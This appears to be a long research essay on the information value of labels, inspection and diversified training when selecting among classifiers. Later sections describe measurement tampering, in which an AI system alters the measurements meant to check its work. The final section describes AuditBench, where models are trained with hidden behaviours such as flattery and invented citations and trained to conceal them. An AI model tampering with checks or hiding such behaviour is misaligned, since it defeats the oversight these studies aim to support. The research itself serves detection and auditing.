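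Two earlier papers also use the inequality as a limit on gain. Russo and Zou apply it to perfect information in an appendix, and Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, covers observations that only partly answer a question. Tuisov proves that an observation can improve a decision by at most the largest possible loss times √(I/2). The largest loss in our pool is the 30 points between a good candidate and a bad one, so the limit for 3 bits is again 31 points. Neither paper deals with inspectors choosing among classifiers.

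### Spread matters more than bits

The limit is proportional to σ, the spread of the pool, and to the square root of the information. For a given judgment, a pool with twice the spread has twice the limit, but achieving the same increase through better judgment takes four times as many bits.

If the accuracies in a pool of classifiers follow a bell curve, 3 bits can raise accuracy by at most 2.04 standard deviations. For D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, that limit would be 4.9 percentage points on heavily pixelated photographs and 0.6 on brightened ones.

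We can check the formula against Jordan's networks. Their true accuracies differ little, so the inequality limits the gain from choosing among 10,000 of them to 0.14 points. The network with the highest true accuracy would beat the average by about 0.13 points, just under that limit.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives a limit of the same form on how much adjusting a language model can raise its score. He observes that a better algorithm can't exceed this limit. Exceeding it requires a starting distribution with fatter tails, meaning one that produces exceptional answers more often. For classifiers, this favors training varied candidates over training many similar ones.

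We can also calculate the most a given number of bits could gain in the cow and camel pool. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the practice of valuing information by the decisions it improves back at least to Blackwell's comparison of experiments. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) describes a definition that fits this case, the highest expected payoff achievable with mutual information capped at a given amount. Under that definition, the first bit is worth up to 15.1 points, the second another 6.9 and the third another 4.3.

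Monteiro Paes and colleagues found an exact formula for this kind of maximum. Their setting is a language model that developers adjust toward high-scoring answers while limiting how far it drifts from the original. If P is the original distribution and Q the best adjusted one, the gain equals

λ × [D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)].

D is the divergence in nats, calculated differently in each direction, and λ is the penalty per nat of drift. If P is picking candidates at random and Q is picking them with the best use of one bit, the formula gives the same 15.1 points.

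These are all upper limits, and the actual benefit of information can fall far short of them. Tuisov gives an example with two unknown facts. With numbers added, one is a fair coin toss that hardly matters to the decision, and the other has a 10% chance of being true, but a mistake about it does 100 times as much harm. Learning the result of the toss provides 1 bit and learning the other fact provides 0.47 bits, but the 0.47 bits are worth 20 times as much. An inspector can likewise learn a lot about candidates, such as which were trained on the same machine, without learning anything about how they'll perform in deployment.

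### Keeping the best of N

Inspectors sometimes rank candidates instead of passing or rejecting them, and the developer keeps the one at the top. The usual measure of how much selection this involves is

ln N − (N − 1)/N nats,

where N is the number of candidates compared. It is the divergence between the distribution of winners and the distribution of ordinary candidates. For N = 64 it comes to 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits.

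That is less than the log₂ 64 = 6 bits needed to name one candidate out of 64, because the winner of a particular batch need not be exceptional overall. Each candidate has a rank u between 0 and 1, its place among everything the training procedure could produce. Ordinary candidates are spread evenly over that range, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which is high near 1 but not zero below it. The divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over the winners. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N nats. For large N the subtracted term approaches 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

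*Learning to summarize from human feedback* presents the formula as exact in a footnote, and later papers repeated it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. As N grows, keeping the best of N makes the good outcome nearly certain. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit. Mroueh gave a second proof and showed that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that ties don't occur.

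Ties lower the divergence below what the formula gives when an inspector can tell good from bad but sees no differences among the good. If one in eight candidates in a large supply is good, an inspector who compares ten at a time finds a good one 74% of the time. The divergence is then 1.4 bits, while the formula gives 2.0. The divergence can't exceed 3 bits, however many candidates the inspector compares.

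Keeping the best of N candidates uses its bits efficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with three common training methods on a safety task and a summary task. For a given divergence, it came close to the largest possible gain in score, while the training methods fell well short. But reaching a large divergence takes many candidates. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) estimates that 10 nats, or about 14 bits, would require about 60,000 samples.

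### The ceiling on selection

The researcher John Wentworth explains the consequence in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, an essay about hiring. If half the population passes a test, requiring a pass is one bit of search. With k bits of requirements, one person in 2^k qualifies, so an employer has to test about 2^k people to find one. Testing everyone alive would provide about 34 bits, and the employer still couldn't hire anyone better than the best person in the world. Teaching people the skills scales much better, because each added skill adds roughly its own teaching time but multiplies the number of people to test. Wentworth notes that correlations between skills weaken this effect but don't change the overall conclusion.

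The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. Suppose one candidate in eight ignores the background, one in eight ignores the watermark, and one in eight ignores the camera, all independently. Selecting for each property takes 3 bits. A developer has to train about 8 candidates to find one with the first property, 64 to find one with the first two, and 512 to find one with all three. Training candidates directly against the inspector's verdicts, the counterpart of teaching, has its own difficulties.

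Fallible inspectors add to the work, and as good candidates become rarer, the number of verdicts needed grows much faster than the number of passes a candidate must get. If inspectors independently pass 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, and one candidate in eight is good, then a candidate with three passes has a 90% chance of being good, and finding one takes about 20 verdicts. When one in 1,024 is good (10 bits), a candidate with seven passes has a 94% chance of being good. But finding one takes about 5,800 verdicts on about 4,600 candidates, partly because a good candidate has only a 21% chance of passing all seven inspections.

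These figures apply when each verdict concerns a single candidate. Wentworth once conjectured that observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of control over an outcome. He posed the question in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* and then disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. In it, a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Someone who guesses the password at random can send about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it can send the full million.

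A pool of classifiers can have a modest password of this kind. Suppose a developer who doesn't know how rare good candidates are compares the 64 candidates' predictions and sees that they fall into two camps, one of 8 and one of 56. If the camps are equally likely to be the good one, finding out which it is takes 1 bit. If it is the camp of 8, that bit lets the developer discard 56 candidates, which is 3 bits of selection. One verdict from the 80/20 inspector on any candidate identifies the good camp 80% of the time. The expected accuracy is then 84%, which is higher than two independent passes achieve when the developer treats each candidate separately.

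## Choosing with a few labels where the candidates disagree

A developer who labels deployment photographs to estimate the share of good candidates can also use those labels to choose a candidate. The developer can also compare other sources of bits with labels. If a day of inspecting classifiers narrows the pool no further than ten labels would, buying the labels is the better choice.

### What one label is worth

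A label with two possible values provides at most 1 bit, so identifying one candidate among 64 equally likely ones takes at least 6 labels. Finding any one of the 8 good candidates takes at least 3, if all 64 are equally likely to be good. These minimums can be reached only if the right candidate never errs and each photograph splits the remaining candidates in half. If the right candidate is correct only 90% of the time and its errors are unpredictable, a label provides at most 0.53 bits about which candidate it is, and the minimum of 6 rises to about 12.

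A verdict from the inspector who passes 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones provides as much evidence as between three and four labels. Good candidates get 90% of deployment photographs right and bad ones 60%, so a right answer multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 1.5, which is 0.58 bits of evidence, and a wrong answer divides them by 4, which is 2 bits against. For a good candidate, this averages 0.33 bits in its favour per label, compared with 1.2 bits per verdict. But one label tests all 64 candidates at once, whereas the inspector has to judge each separately, so four labels provide about as much evidence on every candidate as 64 verdicts, one for each.

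### Grading every candidate on the same photographs

A developer can simply label m random deployment photographs, run all N candidates on them and keep the top scorer. Lee and colleagues prove that the following number of labels is enough:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

Here Δ is the accuracy gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. A candidate's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than Δ/2 with probability at most 2exp(−mΔ²/2). The probability that this happens to at least one of the N candidates is therefore at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). If it happens to none of them, the best candidate has the highest measured accuracy. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

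In the cow and camel pool, good and bad candidates are 30 points apart, so with N = 64 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 175 labels. This guarantee holds however the candidates' errors are related, but in practice far fewer labels are usually needed. If the candidates err independently, the top scorer on 20 random photographs is good more than 98% of the time.

The size of the pool matters much less than the gap between candidates. Cutting the pool from 64 candidates to 2 lowers the number of labels the guarantee requires only from 175 to 98, because that number grows with the logarithm of the pool size. Shrinking the gap from 30 points to 1 raises it from 175 to about 157,000. But a developer who picks the worse of two candidates one point apart loses only one point.

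### Why disputed photographs are worth more

When two candidates give the same answer to a photograph, they are both right or both wrong, so its label doesn't help the developer choose between them. Only labels for photographs on which they disagree can help, and the developer can find those photographs without any labels by running both candidates and comparing their answers.

In the running example, 39% of deployment photographs show an animal on unusual terrain. If good candidates keep their 95% accuracy on customary terrain, they must score 82% on unusual terrain to average 90%. Bad candidates score 95% on customary terrain and 5% on unusual terrain. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, a good and a bad candidate disagree on about 37% of photographs, and the good one is right on 91% of those. After three disputed photographs are labelled, the candidate with more right answers is the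 good one 98% of the time. Labelling photographs at random would take about eight labels to find three disputed ones. The number of labels that Hoeffding's guarantee requires for two candidates falls more sharply, from 98 to 13, because the accuracy gap is 82 points on disputed photographs instead of 30.

Labeling only the photographs on which the candidates disagree saves more labels when disagreement is rarer. If two candidates disagree on 1% of inputs, a developer who labels at random uses 99 labels in 100 on photographs that cannot show which candidate is better. But scores on disputed photographs do not estimate accuracy in deployment. A bad candidate gets 9% of them right even though its deployment accuracy is 60%, so the developer still needs to label some randomly chosen photographs to learn how well the chosen classifier will work.

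### Choosing from pools of existing models

Research on active model selection extends this idea to large pools, with a program choosing which example a person labels next. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents MODEL SELECTOR, a method that starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. After each label, it multiplies the probabilities of the models that answered correctly by 1 − ε and the others by ε, then rescales them all to sum to 1. It then chooses the example whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of these probabilities most.

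The number ε stands for the best model's error rate, but setting it to the actual error rate works poorly. If the best model is 90% accurate, a right answer would raise a model's probability ninefold relative to a model that answered wrongly. That is too much for leading models of similar accuracy, because when just one of two such models is right, it is the better one only slightly more than half the time. Okanovic and colleagues choose a larger ε through trial runs of the selection that use the models' most common answers in place of true labels.

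They tested the method on 18 collections of more than 1,500 pretrained models in total. It needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model in a collection, and up to 72% fewer to find a model within one percentage point of the best. For the one-point target, the method saved labels in 14 of the 18 collections, made no difference in one and needed more labels than the best alternative in three. It did worst on Drift, a collection with a large shift between training and deployment data, where it needed 24% more. The rehearsal had set ε to 0.5 for Drift, a value at which labels no longer change the probabilities and the choice of examples is effectively random.

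Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, reduced the number of labels further with a method called CODA. It combines all the models' predictions into a consensus answer for each example, compares each model with the consensus to estimate roughly how often that model mistakes one category for another, and then corrects the estimate with true labels. In 26 tasks with 9 to 240 models each, CODA picked a model within one point of the best after fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and after fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Identifying one model in such pools takes between 3 and 8 bits, so 25 labels is not far above the theoretical minimum.

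CODA beat all its competitors in 18 of the tasks, but sometimes did worse than labelling randomly chosen examples. After each of the first 100 labels, Kay and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by using the model each method then preferred, and they added up these losses. CODA's total loss was 6.1 times that of random labelling on a task about grammatical sentences and 2.3 times on one about toxic comments. They attribute both failures to a combination of unbalanced categories and biased models. The best model for toxic comments, for instance, was right on 98% of the common category but only 54% of the rare one. CODA's total loss was also about 65% higher than that of random labelling on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital.

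CODA would start with a poor estimate of the candidates' accuracy in the cow and camel pool. The 56 bad candidates would dominate the consensus, so the good ones would look inaccurate. Labels could correct this, but the first few would be needed to undo the initial estimate.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) extends active selection from classifiers to language models that write their answers. On all 23 datasets tested, its method, Select-LLM, found the best model with fewer labels than the strongest competing method needed, with reductions of up to 82%.

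### Training the candidates to disagree

Active selection cannot help if every model in the pool relies on the background. To address this, Lee and colleagues built DivDis around their cow and camel example. DivDis trains the candidates to differ before anyone chooses among them. It requires unlabelled photographs from deployment as well as the labelled training set.

The developer trains one network with several heads. A head is a final layer that turns the network's shared features into a prediction, so each head acts as a separate classifier. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

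- **Errors on the training set.** Every head has to label the training photographs correctly.
- **Mutual information between heads.** For each pair of heads, this term measures how well one head's answers on the unlabelled photographs predict the other's. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent.
- **Lopsided answers.** An optional term penalizes a head whose overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" on the unlabelled photographs are far from those expected. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every photograph the same label.

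Rewarding disagreement would not work as well as penalizing mutual information. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another disagrees with it completely but uses the same features, and their mutual information is at its maximum. In a simple test with points on a plane, two heads first learned almost the same rule, then diverged as the penalty took effect.

The developer next ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top-ranked ones, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. They also describe choosing a head by labelling randomly selected photographs or by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on.

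They tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, after removing every training image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The score was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary network scored 7%, and DivDis scored 82%. Two networks trained independently scored 35% together, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36% because neither network was good.

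On this task and a similar one with photographs of celebrities, DivDis with 4 deployment labels beat two other methods that used 128. One added the labelled examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. Choosing between two finished heads takes at most 1 bit, whereas both alternatives had to build a new classifier from the labels. But the comparison overstates the value of the 4 labels, because only DivDis also used unlabelled deployment images.

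The gains were smaller on real chest X-rays, where ordinary classifiers detect a collapsed lung partly from the drain used to treat it. For patients without a drain, the chance that the classifier ranked a random diseased patient above a random healthy one rose from 71.7% to 73.7%. DivDis can also miss a cue that is hard to learn. In a test with images made of four parts, each of which predicted the label perfectly, the best of four heads scored 53% on the hardest part, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained for that part alone reached 69%.

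### How much should the candidates disagree?

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT at about the same time. D-BAT trains separate models one after another. The first model learns normally, and the second has to fit the training set while contradicting the first on as many unlabelled examples as possible. Training both together proved unstable. On a tumour-detection task with images from several hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital rose from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from that hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different hospital. On photographs of household and office objects, D-BAT made almost no difference.

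Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can add a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training images, the second model can learn to detect them and disagree with the first model only on those images, without learning any new cue for the task.

Both methods also depend on the share of unlabelled examples on which the competing rules disagree. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this share the mix rate in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In the cow and camel example, 39% of the photographs show an animal on unusual terrain, so the mix rate is 39%. Daniels and colleagues prove that D-BAT's penalty reaches its minimum on the correct pair of rules only at a mix rate of 100%. DivDis requires the two rules to be statistically independent, which means a mix rate of 50% when both categories are equally common.

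A small departure does little harm to DivDis. At a mix rate of 39%, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier share just 0.04 bits of mutual information. At 10% they share 0.53 bits, so the penalty pushes the heads to disagree on photographs where both rules give the same, correct answer. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured the effect on images that combine a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Each method had its own best mix rate, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates.

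ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains the heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled photographs. The developer sets a lower limit on the mix rate, such as 10%. For each photograph, the program calculates the probability that one head labels it "cow" and the other "camel", and selects the photographs with the highest probabilities. Training then increases the heads' confidence in those opposing labels. The program does the same with the labels reversed, and does not train the heads to disagree on the remaining photographs. The share of photographs selected starts at zero and grows until it reaches the limit. A correct pair of heads incurs no penalty as long as both kinds of disagreement are at least as common as the developer assumed.

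Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets, varying the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a limit of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a limit of 50% did best at 50% and above but poorly below that. They also tested the original Waterbirds images, where a few of the training images and about half of the unlabelled ones show birds on unusual backgrounds.

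| Method | Ideal mix rate with balanced categories | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, limit 50% | 50% or more | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 50% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, limit 10% | 10% or more | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | – | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 100% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE's lead over DivDis is smaller than the variation between runs. Daniels and colleagues also used test labels to choose which head to score as the bird classifier, so the table shows how good the best head was but not how many labels a developer would need to find it.

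ACE's main weakness is in setting the limit. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data clearly worsens, but they already knew the true mix rates when they decided how much worsening counted as clear. The heads can also satisfy ACE by disagreeing over something irrelevant to the task.

### Detecting false measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI system alters the measurements people use to check its work. A detector has to separate real successes from fakes, where the measurements look good but the outcome was not. The training examples came from situations with trustworthy measurements, where the measurements look good exactly when the outcome was good. ACE treated the examples with possible tampering as unlabelled, and about 10% of them were fakes.

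Choosing between the two heads required no extra labels. Tampering can make a bad outcome look good but never the reverse, so the head that outputs "bad" whenever the two disagree must track the actual outcome. Knowing how tampering works supplied the one bit that a label would otherwise have provided.

On a task about guarding a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for contradictions among several measurements. On a task with generated stories, it beat DivDis and two simple baselines but not the best method. ACE does not use contradictions among measurements, so it might still work against a system that tampers with all of them consistently.

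### When disagreement does not produce a good candidate

Benoit and colleagues assumed that the best head is always chosen, so their experiments tested only the quality of the pool. Replacing the best combination of network architecture and pretraining method with the second best lowered accuracy by as much as 20 points. The best combination differed between datasets, and good results on ImageNet did not reliably predict which one it would be.

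Adding heads did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether it trained two models or five. DivDis stayed near 50% over the same range, and in another test its performance fell as the number of heads rose to 64.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement among the candidates does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. For n unlabelled examples with two categories, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data, even though every pair agrees on at most half of the unlabelled examples and none is more accurate on them than guessing. For 100 photographs, there can be 199 such classifiers. Diverse candidates help only if the network and its pretraining already favour rules that work in deployment.

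## What people can tell by inspecting a classifier

A developer with no labels from deployment can examine how each candidate classifier reaches its answers. If an inspector finds that a candidate identifies cows by the grass around them, the inspector can reject it without needing a photograph of a cow in the desert. The number of bits an inspection provides depends on how often inspectors pass good candidates and how often they pass bad ones, but many experiments report only one of these rates.

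### What an inspector can look at

An explanation of a single prediction lists the parts of the input that most affected it. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes words from a document in thousands of combinations and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the classifier on close variants of that document, and the words with the largest weights form the explanation. On simple classifiers that used at most ten features per input, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered.

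A heat map colours each pixel of an image by its effect on the classifier's output. It shows which pixels matter but not why. If the patch around a cow's legs is bright, the classifier might be using the legs or the grass between them.

An inspector can also look inside the network, where each input produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation seldom has a recognizable meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as female pronouns. The inspector works out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

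### Choosing between two classifiers from explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no expertise in machine learning could choose the better of two classifiers. Both sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The researchers trained the first on the original posts, which contain accidental clues. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. They trained the second after removing many such clues by hand.

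On held-out posts, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

Participants saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation. They were good at picking the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with a cruder kind of explanation, and much better when a program chose posts whose explanations covered a wide range of words.

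With only two classifiers to choose from, a participant could provide at most 1 bit. Someone who is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits on average, and someone who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53. With these two classifiers, they would gain 2.9 and 4.7 percentage points respectively over a coin toss, out of a possible 5.85.

The task was fairly easy, because "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. In a simulation closer to our candidate pool, the researchers trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. The gap came from ten artificial features that predicted the answer in the training data but not in the test data. A simulated user chose the better classifier more reliably with LIME explanations than with cruder ones. Because this user automatically distrusted any artificial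 feature that appeared in an explanation, the simulation tested whether explanations reveal a misleading cue, but not whether a person would recognize it as misleading.

In a smaller experiment, 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning judged a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained it on images in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. After seeing ten predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

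The students never judged a good classifier, so we can calculate only an upper limit on the evidence their trust provides. If all of them would have trusted a good classifier, a student's trust after seeing the explanations would provide log₂(27/3) = 3.2 bits, compared with 1.4 bits before. It would provide no evidence if the explanations would have made the students equally suspicious of a good classifier.

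### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on classifiers that relied on a misleading cue and on classifiers that did not. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, planted in one category of the training images. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved.

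The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the simplest kind of heat map, classifiers that relied on the tag scored 0.65 on tagged hand X-rays, and clean classifiers scored 0.56. On tagged dog photographs the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the clean classifiers looked slightly more reliant on the tag. An inspector who rejected every candidate whose heat map highlighted the tag would probably reject many clean ones.

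An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the heat maps didn't clearly show when a classifier relied on the tag. Even an inspector who knew to look for the blurred background had trouble detecting it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and warned some of them about possible misleading cues. Among people who got neither a warning nor an explanation, the median rating was 4 for both clean and cue-reliant classifiers. Among those who got heat maps but no warning, it was 4 for clean classifiers and 3 for cue-reliant ones, which is lower but not a clear rejection. The only group that rejected the cue-reliant classifiers, with a median of 2, had received the warning and scores showing how strongly each prediction depended on named concepts.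 We can't convert these medians into bits because they don't show how many people would have passed each classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The husky experiment is compatible with either view. Snow is easy to see, one of the ten photographs showed a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf, and 12 of the 27 students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, so for many of them the explanations confirmed a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heat maps to confirm a suspected cue, on images that contain it. The inspector then has to think of the cue first, which may be harder than confirming it.

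### Two classifiers that always agree

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has posed the simplest version of the inspector's task. A developer has two classifiers that give the same answer to every input in the available data, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way. The developer has to find out which one, without labels for any inputs on which the classifiers would disagree. If each classifier is equally likely to be the right one, identifying it takes 1 bit of information.

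In a relaxed version of the problem, the developer may look at unlabelled inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. DivDis and ACE, which train classifiers to disagree, both need such inputs. The hard version does not allow them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) proposes a method for the hard version, called SHIFT.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses' by adding a simple last layer to a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not determine whether the classifier should use gender or profession. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

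To correct this, a program identified the 67 internal features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. The researchers examined each one, reading the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession because they seemed to be about gender, and switched those off. As an optional final step, they retrained the classifier's last layer on the original biographies.

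| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Last layer retrained as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced set with correct labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups in the last column are the four combinations of gender and profession. SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on the balanced set, without using any labels from that set.

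The method depends on features that people can interpret. The researchers tried the same procedure on individual neurons but gave up because almost none had a recognizable meaning. Accuracy reached only 75.5% even when they used labels from the balanced set to choose which neurons to switch off.

### Sixty-seven judgments and one decision

The researchers made a yes-or-no judgment on each of 67 features and kept 12. Nearly all these judgments followed from one decision, that the target was profession and not gender. Given that decision, anyone who could recognize a feature about gender would have produced almost the same list. The contribution of human judgment therefore can't be measured by the number of bits the judgments could carry, which is at most 67, or by the number needed to state which 12 features they kept, which is about 42.

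In the same study, a program used the gender labels for the balanced set to switch off the 55 features that contributed most to accuracy on gender. Profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with the human judgments. The program could replace a person in reading the features, but a person still had to decide that gender was the wrong target. Under a proposal to sort the features automatically into two clusters, one for gender and one for profession, the person would make only that decision, which is worth 1 bit.

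In a separate experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues' participants showed similar agreement when they deleted words that seemed irrelevant from the worse newsgroup classifier. At least half the participants chose 174 of the about 200 deleted words, and all of them chose 68. Most of the deletions applied one shared idea of which words have nothing to do with religion, so together they are a smaller contribution than their number suggests.

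The count of 1 bit assumes that gender and profession are the only two possibilities. An inspector who begins with 100 equally plausible cues needs 6.6 bits to settle on gender. Reading the features could supply those bits even if the inspector did not suspect gender beforehand, because 55 of the 67 features are about gender, which is hard to miss. But the researchers who judged the features had also built the dataset around gender, so the experiment does not measure how well someone without that knowledge would have done.

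SHIFT's single decision raised accuracy by 26.6 percentage points, and by 31.2 with retraining. If the developer had only been choosing between the original classifier and the retrained one, picking the better one would have gained 15.6 points on average over picking at random. SHIFT gained more because it started from the bad classifier and built a better one. It can therefore help even when training has produced no good classifier to choose.

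### Features that are as hard to tell apart as the classifiers

Marks describes a case where he expects SHIFT to fail. One classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart humans think they are true. The two agree on every statement that humans can check. An inspector of the second classifier may find a feature that is active on statements smart humans believe, but the texts that activate it could look just like the texts that activate a feature for truth. Telling the features apart would then be as hard as telling the classifiers apart, and the inspector would gain none of the 1 bit needed to choose between the two classifiers.

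Inspection should work better when a bad classifier has to use information that a good one doesn't need. Marks's example is measurement tampering. A classifier that is supposed to report whether a diamond is still in its vault might actually report whether the cameras show one. Its answer would then always depend on the cameras, and an inspector can look for that dependence. Similarly, a truth classifier would be suspect if its answers depended on how smart the questioner seemed.

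There is also some dispute about whether SHIFT solved the hard version. The researchers used the Pile, a large collection of general text, to help interpret the features. A critic pointed out that the Pile presumably contains passages about female professors and male nurses, on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier disagree. On this view, much of SHIFT's success came from the outside text, and SHIFT is closer to a solution of the relaxed version.

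Marks replied that the training biographies alone would have worked about as well. Some features are active only on female pronouns, and a reader would notice that in any text. The biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers that hypothesis too strange to take seriously. His reply is a prediction, and it relies on the inspector's prior knowledge of which features are plausible. The study used no extra labels or biographies.

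### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested inspection on 270 small networks whose behaviour they could check afterwards. They trained the networks to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training strings. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. The rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which never appeared in training. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers on the unfamiliar ones varied widely from network to network.

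Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the networks' attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input a network uses. Some heads consistently distinguished the places where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones. They guessed that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those that had the head followed the nesting rule. The head was present in 68% of the networks that followed the rule. Finding the head is weaker evidence if the rule was more common to begin with. It provides 4.6 bits if half the networks followed the rule and 3.4 bits if 70% did.

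The researchers could have predicted the rule from training settings, such as the number of layers, without looking inside the network. Using only these settings, a method ranked a random nesting network above a random network of another kind 95% of the time, compared with 85% using the heads. When the test networks all shared a combination of settings new to both methods, the training settings did little better than guessing, at 54%, while the heads still reached 73%. Candidates that differ only in their random seed are more like this second test, so inspecting them can add information.

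The heads were weaker evidence on a second task. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turned statements into questions. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a good model moves "does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front, while a bad one moves "doesn't", the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules gave the same answer on every training sentence. The researchers looked for a head that picks out the main clause's auxiliary, and their reported rates imply the following counts.

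| | Good models | Bad models |
|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 |

In this population, finding the head multiplies the odds that a model is good by (45/53)/(14/26), or about 1.6, which is 0.7 bits of evidence. Not finding it is stronger evidence, at 1.6 bits against the model being good.

A feature can help predict a classifier's behaviour without causing it. Bracket networks with one type of attention head were more likely to follow the nesting rule, yet they followed it more closely when the researchers disabled the attention patterns. In the language models, disabling the heads changed almost nothing.

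### Auditors in search of hidden flaws

Since 2025, several groups have tested auditors on language models with planted flaws. Like someone inspecting a classifier, the auditor must pass good models and reject bad ones, though the models in these tests are not classifiers.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. Further training made the models less likely to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then audited each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that many others have since surpassed. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue.

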